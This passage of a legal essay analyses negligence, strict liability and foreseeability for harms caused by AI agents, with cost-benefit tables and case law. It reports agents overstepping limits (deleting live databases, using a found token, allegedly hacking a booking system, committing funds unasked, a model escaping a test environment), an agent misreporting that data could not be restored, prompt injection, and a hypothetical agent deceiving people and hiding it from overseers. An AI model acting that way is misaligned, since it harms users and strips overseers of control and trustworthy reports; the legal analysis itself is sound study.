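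It is important to consider the precautions one at a time. In the $5 million case, the approval step is worth its cost by itself, but the two precautions together cost $100,000 and prevent only $85,000 of expected harm. A defence lawyer could therefore wrongly argue that the company was entitled to take neither. A plaintiff's lawyer could make the opposite mistake by comparing the cost of the audit with the full $100,000 of expected harm, when the chemist would already have prevented most of it.

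A plaintiff who proves carelessness must still prove causation. The approval step would prevent three in four fires, so a jury could easily conclude that it would have prevented this one. The audit would prevent only two in five of the fires that get past the chemist, so the chip factory could prove that skipping the audit was careless and still lose, unless the details of the fire helped its case or the court relaxed the burden of proof, as in *Zuchowicz*.

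### When nobody knows the probability

The developer of a new agent has no accident record from which to calculate a 2% risk. Jurors can still divide a precaution's cost by the possible loss to find how much it must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. If the possible loss is a $5 million fire, the $40,000 approval step is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a fire by more than 0.8 percentage points. For a $100 million fire, the threshold is only 0.04 points.

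Suppose the experts agree that the chemist would catch three-quarters of the dangerous orders, but their estimates of the yearly chance of a fire range from 0.5% to 5%. The approval step lowers that chance by between about 0.4 and 3.75 percentage points. In the $5 million case, the verdict depends on which expert the jury believes, and the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, may lose. In the $100 million case, omitting the step was careless whichever estimate is right.

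Comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm is much less useful when the possible loss is enormous and the probability is a guess. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe amounts to $1 million of expected harm, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance amounts to $100 million. Spending $10 million to remove the risk would be wasteful on the first estimate but justified on the second.

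Developers should not automatically benefit from this uncertainty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict an agent's benefits while accepting their lawyers' argument that nobody could have predicted its harms. Testing is also a precaution, and if a week of simulated orders would have shown whether the risk was closer to 0.5% or 5%, a company that skipped the test to save a few thousand dollars was probably careless for that reason alone.

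### Keating's objection

Applying the formula to a fatal accident requires putting a price on a life. Gregory Keating objects to weighing costs and benefits in this way when the harm is death or serious injury. Money cannot compensate the dead, and the people who save money by omitting a precaution are often not the people it would have protected. He would require companies to keep reducing such risks until further precautions threatened the activity itself. Similarly, US workplace safety law requires employers to protect workers from toxic substances as far as is feasible.

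Suppose the warehouse fire would kill a night guard next door. If jurors valued his life at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport regulators use, the audit would prevent $26,000 of expected harm. That is less than the audit's $60,000 cost, so the company could skip it. Under Keating's standard, the company would have to pay for the audit if it could do so and stay in business.

His standard also has drawbacks. Money a company spends on a very small risk is no longer available for larger ones, and a rich company would owe its neighbours more care than a poor one doing the same work. But he is right that the formula leaves out who bears the risk and who gains from it. Jurors can consider this without a new rule, because their instructions do not require them to follow a calculation. Abungu observes that the law has long given special weight to life and bodily integrity, often above competing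 commercial interests.

California's legislature endorsed the general principle in SB 53, a 2025 statute that requires frontier AI developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. Ramakrishnan quotes its finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A legislative finding gives a reason for a statute but does not create a duty that an injured person can enforce. A plaintiff could still cite this one as evidence of what California expects of developers. It would not settle the disagreement between Hand and Keating, because both approaches are compatible with proportional care.

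### From carelessness to intent

US courts distinguish several degrees of fault. The definitions vary somewhat between states, and those in the table are typical.

| Degree of fault | Typical meaning | The chemical warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not it noticed the risk | The company never considers that the agent might order chemicals that react with its stock |
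| Gross negligence | The defendant departed drastically from ordinary care | The company lets the agent order any chemical in any quantity and never checks what arrives |
| Recklessness | The defendant knew of a serious risk, or of facts that made it obvious, and left out a precaution that was cheap by comparison | The agent has already caused two small fires, and managers refuse to pay for a chemist |
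| Intent | The defendant wanted the harm or knew that it was substantially certain | A manager uses the agent to burn down a competitor's building |

The neighbours' compensation is the same in every row if the damage is the same. Gross negligence matters mainly for other reasons, such as its effect on contracts that limit liability. California's supreme court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a company generally cannot use a contract to escape liability for its future gross negligence, so a developer's terms of service may protect it only from claims of ordinary negligence.

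Courts can usually award punitive damages when the defendant was at least reckless. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank was prone to catch fire in rear-end collisions. There was evidence that Ford's managers knew of the danger and could have fixed it at little cost per car. A cost-benefit analysis is therefore a poor defence for a company that knew people would be burned and decided against a cheap repair. English courts award punitive damages much more rarely, but they may do so when the defendant expected to profit from the wrong even after paying compensation.

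The same omission can become more serious as warnings accumulate. A company that gave a coding agent unrestricted power to delete data before anyone had reported such an accident might have been merely careless. If a company did so after its own engineers had described the PocketOS deletion and proposed an inexpensive approval step, a jury could find it reckless.

### Losses too large to pay

The Hand formula requires the greatest care against catastrophes, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause will disregard liability beyond their assets. This problem may arise for a start-up over ordinary accidents, and for a large developer over disasters such as a model helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

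Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three safety programmes for a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, assuming the developer must pay for any catastrophe up to the limit of its assets.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Programme plus the developer's expected loss | Programme plus everyone's expected loss |
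|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society by a wide margin, but a developer that considers only its own finances will choose the basic one under strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because it may avoid liability entirely if it takes enough care. Under negligence, unlike strict liability, the company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy.

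His figures support this for the advanced programme. If a jury would accept that programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, whereas the basic programme would cost $60 million in total. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, since the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. If jurors insisted on that programme, a purely self-interested developer would be better off choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore produces better results than strict liability in this example only if the developer expects jurors to accept less care than the formula requires.

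Insurance could help, because an insurer with enough money to pay a large claim has reason to check how carefully its customer behaves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers sometimes reduce harm and sometimes increase it. They can increase it because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires the cover.

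### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks while they still can. When a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on the expected harm from that catastrophe.

In his example, an agent running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The jury also finds that deploying the agent carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

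Present law does not come close to allowing this. To obtain punitive damages, a plaintiff must usually prove malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks that proof will be impossible in most AI cases. The award in his example is also 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, he adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the law.

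Jurors would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, and have to make it before they can learn anything from a failure of the system. This is true, but punitive damages would be proportional to the jury's estimate. In the clinical trial case, an estimate of 0.2% produces punitive damages of $2 billion. An estimate of 0.02% would reduce them to $200 million, and an estimate of 2% would raise them to $20 billion.

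Weil acknowledges that his plan would fail if near misses were rare, because developers would not expect to pay. Developers might also learn to prevent small, visible failures without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore base the award partly on whether the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so a developer unable to find affordable cover could not deploy.

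The other half of Weil's proposal is strict liability. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he writes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), courts consider whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer used well-established safety techniques. A developer could use all of them and still release an agent that nobody knows how to make safe. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the resulting harm, and so would have a reason to invent better techniques or delay the release.

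Some legislative proposals go in this direction. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, covers cases such as an agent that steals strangers' identities after a user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group concerned with catastrophic risks, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Developers are least able to pay for harm of this kind, so strict liability would have a limited effect on their behaviour without insurance or some other source of money.

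### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan objects that a developer under strict liability would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. His example is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people will use the answer well, but a few may use it to hurt themselves. If the developer must pay in every such case, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if providing the information was unjustified.

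Weil would address this by subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the medicine question, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and probably no government could run one.

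Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid some of these problems, though Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid without human help is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders. As such models become common, releasing one may sometimes prevent more attacks than it enables.

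He also denies that negligence is as narrow as Weil thinks. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where they cannot avoid a substantial risk. Courts tolerate unnecessary car trips because society does, and Ramakrishnan sees no comparable tolerance for releasing a dangerous agent. He thinks a developer that admitted it could not control the danger would invite punitive damages.

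He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This is only modest evidence against Weil, because many of the early suits are about chatbots and suicide, a danger developers already knew about. No court has yet decided whether it is careless to release an agent whose failure no known technique would have prevented.

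The argument about benefits is strongest when a person misuses a generally useful capability. It is much weaker when an agent steals identities on its own initiative, since nothing valuable is lost if developers hesitate to release agents that do this. Ramakrishnan partly accepts this point, and would let the jury infer that the developer was careless, without further evidence, when a model has clearly malfunctioned. The remaining difference is that Weil, unlike Ramakrishnan, would make a developer pay even if it persuaded the jury that it took reasonable care.

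Other scholars doubt that a single rule can suit every kind of AI harm. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply negligence to some kinds, and products liability, strict liability or special legislation to others. Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off even if it made AI safer, because the cost of insuring them against injury might rise by more than the extra safety was worth.

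A legislature could adopt the parts of Weil's plan that address insolvency without adopting strict liability. It could require insurance and allow punitive damages for near misses, but only against developers that failed to take reasonable care. Developers would have some reason to guard against disasters they could never pay for, and those that behaved reasonably would not owe damages for every harmful use of a beneficial model. Ramakrishnan thinks that no liability rule will be enough, and that government or independent experts must check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.

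## What developers, deployers and users should each foresee

A company can be negligent about a danger it never noticed, because constructive knowledge can count as well as actual knowledge. Actual knowledge is what the defendant knew. For a company, it generally includes what employees learned in the course of their work, so an engineer's bug report can count even if no manager read it. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats the defendant as knowing because a reasonable inquiry would have revealed it.

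A company that puts an agent to work without reading what the agent's developer has published about it is in much the same position as the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the forecasts, so their crews did not know the storm was coming. The Second Circuit held the owner liable because a cheap radio would have warned the crews in time.

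Constructive knowledge is enough for compensation, but a plaintiff who also wants punitive damages will look for emails or test results showing that somebody at the company knew of the danger.

### What each party can find out

What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the party's role. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing each party's "epistemic position", meaning the information it had or should have had, and the harms that a reasonably informed actor in the same role would have foreseen from that information. Because the test includes what a party should have known, a company would gain nothing by keeping poor records or skipping safety tests. The proposal comes from computer scientists, but it is close to what negligence law already requires.

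The developer is best placed to know the model's tendencies because it trained and tested the model. It also hears from many customers, so it may notice a pattern in errors that each customer sees only once. Courts also expect manufacturers to be experts. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that makers of asbestos insulation had to keep up with the research and test their own products. But a developer often knows little about where its model will be used. Anthropic had no obvious way of knowing that PocketOS kept its backups near its live data.

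PocketOS, as the deployer, could easily have found that out. The hospital with the scheduling agent likewise knows which patients are critical, who checks the list and how quickly a delay could hurt someone. It doesn't need to understand neural networks to foresee that a bad ranking might kill a patient.

The user knows the instruction and whatever the agent reports back, which may be very little. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was lawful and general, so it is hard to argue that the user should have foreseen the copying. Mukherjee and Chang fear that the deployer and developer will also say they could not have foreseen it, and that the agent's autonomy will shield all three from liability. They propose that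 courts treat the agent's observable features, including its safety measures, as evidence of the choices people made in building and using it. The agent's autonomy is more likely to shield users than developers, because developers can expect that agents with this much freedom will sometimes break rules.

A user is more likely to be liable if the instruction suggests harm, or if the user approves a harmful step the agent proposes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A reasonable user might have expected it to join a waiting list. But if the agent had first reported that it would have to remove someone, and the user had let it continue, the user would have had actual knowledge of the harm.

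Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. Kolt would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. The ability to prevent harm already matters in negligence law, but jurors are not supposed to find a company more careless just because it can afford to pay.

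### How warnings shift responsibility

Deployers learn much of what they know about a model from its system card, in which the developer describes the model's capabilities and its behaviour in tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported tests that simulated serious wrongdoing by the model's users. When the model had broad permissions and was told to act boldly, it often locked those users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions, and a deployer that ignored this advice could hardly claim that similar behaviour was unforeseeable.

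The English case *Holmes v Ashford* (1950) shows how a warning can move responsibility to the person who receives it. A hairdresser dyed a customer's hair, and she developed dermatitis. The dye's maker had warned that it could harm some people's skin and had told hairdressers to test it first, but this one skipped the test. The Court of Appeal held that the maker was not liable, because it had adequately warned the person who would use the dye. A hospital would resemble the hairdresser if the developer had warned it that the scheduling agent misjudged urgent heart cases and the hospital let the agent rank them anyway.

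A notice that AI can make mistakes would help the developer much less, because a hospital couldn't tell from it what to check. A warning also doesn't always excuse a developer who could have removed the danger at little cost. People overlook warnings, and US courts generally expect a manufacturer to adopt a reasonable safer design instead of relying on a warning.

Terms of use can divide losses between a developer and a deployer, but they do not bind a patient who never agreed to them. A term that forbids medical scheduling can also count against the developer, because it is evidence that the developer had thought about the danger. If the developer can see hospitals using the agent for scheduling and does nothing, a jury may give the ban little weight.

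Deployers send information back to developers too. A hospital may be the only party that notices when its agent moves an urgent patient down the list. Once the hospital reports this, the developer has actual knowledge of the problem and can no longer argue that a similar error was unforeseeable. Many US states require manufacturers that discover a serious danger after a sale to warn customers, so the developer may also have to tell other hospitals.

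### When a surprise becomes a known kind of failure

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. Replit's chief executive promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

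The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerns the same kind of interval. In 1947, two men were left paralysed after minor operations in hospital. The hospital had stored its anaesthetic in glass ampoules standing in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The profession did not know of this danger until a textbook described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," Lord Justice Denning said, but he added that failing to realise the danger in 1954 would be negligent.

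In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that published incidents, in which agents exceeded their instructions and did things nobody could undo, have already put harm of that kind within what a deployer knows or ought to know. They advocate an elaborate system for registering and controlling agents, so they have a reason to set the threshold for foreseeability low. They also rely partly on Australian law, under which a risk is foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful.

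*Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986) offers only weak support to a deployer that argues it knew agents sometimes delete things but had no notice of a particular deletion. In *Gordon*, a man slipped on a piece of waxed paper on the museum's steps, and New York's highest court held that the museum's general awareness that there might be litter did not amount to notice of that piece of paper. The museum would have had to find the paper in time, whereas a deployer decides in advance what its agent may delete.

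US courts usually let jurors hear about earlier accidents only if they were substantially similar to the plaintiff's, though many courts are less strict when the plaintiff offers the evidence only to show that the defendant had notice. The maker of Cursor could argue that the Replit incident was different because Replit's agent already had access to the database it deleted, while the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS could answer that both agents destroyed live data without anyone's approval.

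A sensible test is whether the same precaution would have prevented both the Lemkin and PocketOS accidents. Requiring human approval before an agent deletes live data might have prevented both, and a company selling coding agents should have considered it after July 2025. Hiding stray credentials from the agent would probably not have helped Lemkin, so his case gave weaker notice that this precaution was needed. By the summer of 2026, the PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face attack had made it much harder to call an agent's use of unauthorised access unforeseeable.

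How soon an incident counts as notice also depends on who the defendant is. Replit had actual knowledge immediately, and its competitors had strong reason to study what had happened. A software company like PocketOS might reasonably have heard about it within weeks, but a dentist who uses an agent to send reminders might not. A few well-publicised accidents show that a danger is real, but not how often it causes harm. A jury would still need to estimate that frequency when deciding how much a deployer should have spent on prevention.

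### Selecting, instructing and supervising an agent

Kolt finds a model for the deployer's duties in the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Agency. The Restatement makes a principal (the person for whom a human agent acts) liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. This liability depends on the principal's own conduct, so it avoids the difficult question of whether software has committed a tort.

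A hospital could follow the model quite closely. Before selecting the agent, it would check that the agent had performed well on scheduling, and it would give the agent clear instructions about critical patients. Staff would review a sample of the agent's rankings, and the hospital would stop using it if they found serious mistakes. Blycha and colleagues would add a duty to find out which agents are in use. They believe that employees at most organisations use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, and they argue that directors ought to know about the resulting risks.

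Kolt explains that the analogy to human agents fails in several respects. An employer can motivate a human agent with a bonus or the threat of dismissal, but money does not necessarily motivate an AI agent. Many rules for human agents also address disloyalty, while the problem with an AI agent is often that it cannot do an unfamiliar task well. A hospital should therefore put more effort into testing an AI agent than it would into a background check on a new employee.

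AI agents are also harder to supervise. An agent may make thousands of decisions in the time a manager takes to read one, and Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who note that it is awkward to ask people to monitor systems meant to outperform them. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors, but these can fail in the same ways. A deployer that cannot supervise an agent properly may have to give it less to do.

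One difference between AI agents and human employees favours plaintiffs. Claims over careless hiring often fail because the employer had no warning about the particular person it hired. But copies of an AI model share the same tendencies, so a report about one copy is evidence about the others, at least until the developer updates the model.

The Restatement limits the principal's liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. But if courts describe the harm broadly enough, the limit should rarely defeat a claim against a deployer that gave an untested agent a dangerous job.

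### *Moffatt* and *Mobley*

Two cases come up often in discussions of a deployer's liability, but neither is a negligence judgment on a modern AI agent.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. As Blycha and colleagues note, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

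The Air Canada chatbot decision was about reasonable care, but it came from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind courts. The chatbot only answered questions, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether anyone could have foreseen an autonomous system's actions. The passenger could recover a purely financial loss because he was the airline's customer, and a stranger would have had a harder case.

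In the discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was the employers' agent under federal discrimination statutes, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to the company. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated or whether Workday had taken reasonable care. The ruling is relevant here mainly because it suggests that a company supplying an AI system may be liable alongside the customers that use it.

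### Misuse and modification

A developer will often argue that somebody else's act was the real cause of the harm. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a street excavation, severely burning a worker. New York's highest court held that the jury could still hold the contractor liable for failing to put up a proper barrier, because a car entering the site was the danger that made a barrier necessary.

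The same reasoning applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Hu and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks succeeded up to 47% of the time against GPT-4, a much older OpenAI model. If a developer was careless in failing to guard against prompt injection, such an attack does not break the chain of causation. The developer has a better defence if a criminal uses the agent in a way that nobody in the industry had reason to expect, or gets past safeguards that were reasonable at the time.

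Courts treat a deployer's modifications in a similar way, although New York courts have been unusually favourable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine, and a worker injured his hand. The maker was not liable for the design, even though it knew what the employer had done. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a maker may have to warn users of the dangers of foreseeable modifications. Elsewhere, modification may be no defence. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over the explosion of a modified Mustang.

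A deployer that retrains a model to remove its safeguards is in a similar position to the employer in *Robinson*. The developer's argument is much weaker if the deployer switched off approval requests in a settings menu, because the developer designed that option and must have expected people to use it. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A deployer that retrains a model could therefore become strictly liable for defects in the result.

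### Comparative fault and the Tesla verdict

When several people's carelessness contributed to an injury, most US courts have the jury divide responsibility by percentage. *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows how this works when a person and an automated system both fail. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

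The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. Tesla owed 33% of the compensation and all of the punitive damages.

| | Total loss | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
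| All compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |

The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, because he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and had neither read nor followed Tesla's warnings. The jury evidently accepted part of this argument, but it did not regard McGee's recklessness as breaking the chain of causation between Tesla's conduct and the crash. Attention monitoring is, after all, meant to address the danger of distracted driving.

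The verdict may still be overturned or reduced. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the missing features were not standard in 2019 and that manufacturers need not make products foolproof. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Failing that, they want the court to cap punitive damages at about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages.

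Driver assistance is only an analogy for an AI agent, and *Benavides* was a products liability case. McGee was supposed to watch the road at all times, whereas people use agents so they do not have to watch every step. A jury might therefore assign a much smaller percentage of fault to someone who gave an agent an ordinary instruction and left it to work. It could be harsher on a deployer that had switched off approval requests after reading about the Replit incident.

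Jurors have no formula for choosing the percentages. Hu and colleagues propose one, in which each party's share is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose that a safer agent would have reduced the chance of the PocketOS deletion by 30 percentage points, and that better storage of the token would have reduced it by 60. If both companies could have foreseen the deletion and nobody else was responsible, the maker of Cursor would bear a third of the loss and PocketOS two-thirds. In practice, nobody could measure these probabilities so precisely. If the harm was foreseeable, the formula also doesn't account for how careless each party was, which jurors normally consider.

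A plaintiff's share of the fault can determine whether it recovers anything. Marquette University Law School notes that in most states, a driver as much at fault as McGee would have recovered nothing from Tesla for his own injuries. Suppose that PocketOS lost $1 million, that the law allowed it to claim for the data, and that a jury found it 60% responsible. It would recover $400,000 in California, which reduces damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault, but nothing in Texas, which bars recovery by plaintiffs who are more than half at fault.

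Jurisdictions also differ on who bears the loss when one wrongdoer cannot pay. In Florida, each defendant generally owes only its own share, so if the user of an agent is mostly at fault and has no money, an injured stranger bears the user's share of the loss. In England, each wrongdoer who contributed to the same damage usually owes the victim the full amount and must then try to recover the others' shares. Under that rule, a developer found 33% responsible could end up paying the full damages.

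## Limits on what an agent may do

A plaintiff who blames a company for an agent's mistake has to identify something the company should have done differently. Flaws in a model's training are hard to find and explain to a jury, while a missing spending limit is easy to understand. Many negligence claims are therefore likely to involve behavioural bounds, the technical limits on which actions an agent can take, on what scale and with whose approval.

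*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, sets out many of these limits. In one hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept control of the money, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted agreement on baseline practices so that, after an accident, it would be clear who had not followed them. They distinguished these practices from a legal standard of care but thought one could be built on them.

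### Access and isolation

Engineers can limit an agent to the tools and data its task requires. At PocketOS, this limit would have kept the stray token out of the agent's reach. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. The specialists worried that agents often run with all the access of the employees who create them. In a hospital, an employee with access to patient records can build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then get the records through the agent.

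Narrow access takes time to configure, and an agent will sometimes fail because it lacks a tool nobody expected it to need. A plaintiff would argue that the agent could have done its job without the access that led to the harm. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to test this for coding agents, in which the tester removes one permission, restores the project to its original state and runs the task again. If the agent still succeeds, it did not need that permission for the task. A failure proves little, because the agent may have failed for another reason. The test is therefore more useful to a plaintiff than to a company trying to show that broad access was necessary.

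A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can work without reaching live systems or the open internet, so most of its mistakes affect only copies. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand, though such actions are often as mundane as a network request.

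A company that lets an agent experiment on live data would have to explain why a copy was not good enough. In a claim against the maker of Cursor, PocketOS could cite Replit's promise to separate test databases from live ones as evidence that a competitor thought the separation practical. But Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents, and an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

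### Caps, trial runs and approvals

Spending caps limit the cost of a mistake, and rate caps limit how often an agent can repeat it. A company may need both, because an agent could pay the same invoice five times without exceeding a cap on each payment. Shavit and colleagues also suggest pausing agents periodically until a person reviews their work and lets them continue.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not afford this, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

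A spending cap makes an agent only slightly less useful, since a legitimate large purchase just has to wait for someone to raise the limit. Leaving out the cap is therefore hard to defend. The cap has to cover commitments as well as card payments. A cap on card payments alone would not have helped Heyneman, because the agent made a promise before any money moved.

A company can expose an agent's mistakes before they cause harm by testing it on simulated tasks before using it, or by having it list what it is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent began deleting the shared copies, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A list of the planned deletions would have revealed the misunderstanding.

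Small error rates add up over many steps, so testing each step separately is not enough. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will make at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step tasks. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole agent in conditions close to those it will work in. Such tests take time and money, and they cannot cover every situation. The plaintiff's case is strongest when an ordinary test would have revealed the mistake that caused the harm.

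Human approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data without a backup. It also reduces an agent's usefulness more than other limits do, because an agent that stops at midnight to ask a question may have to wait until morning. A plaintiff would argue that one question at the right moment would have prevented the loss, and a jury could easily follow that argument. The defendant may reply that the user would have approved the action.

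### Logs

A log of an agent's actions can help people notice and reverse a mistake before the agent makes another, but it does not prevent the first one. Shavit and colleagues think logs can cover far more of an agent's work than approvals can, because logging barely slows the agent down. They add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

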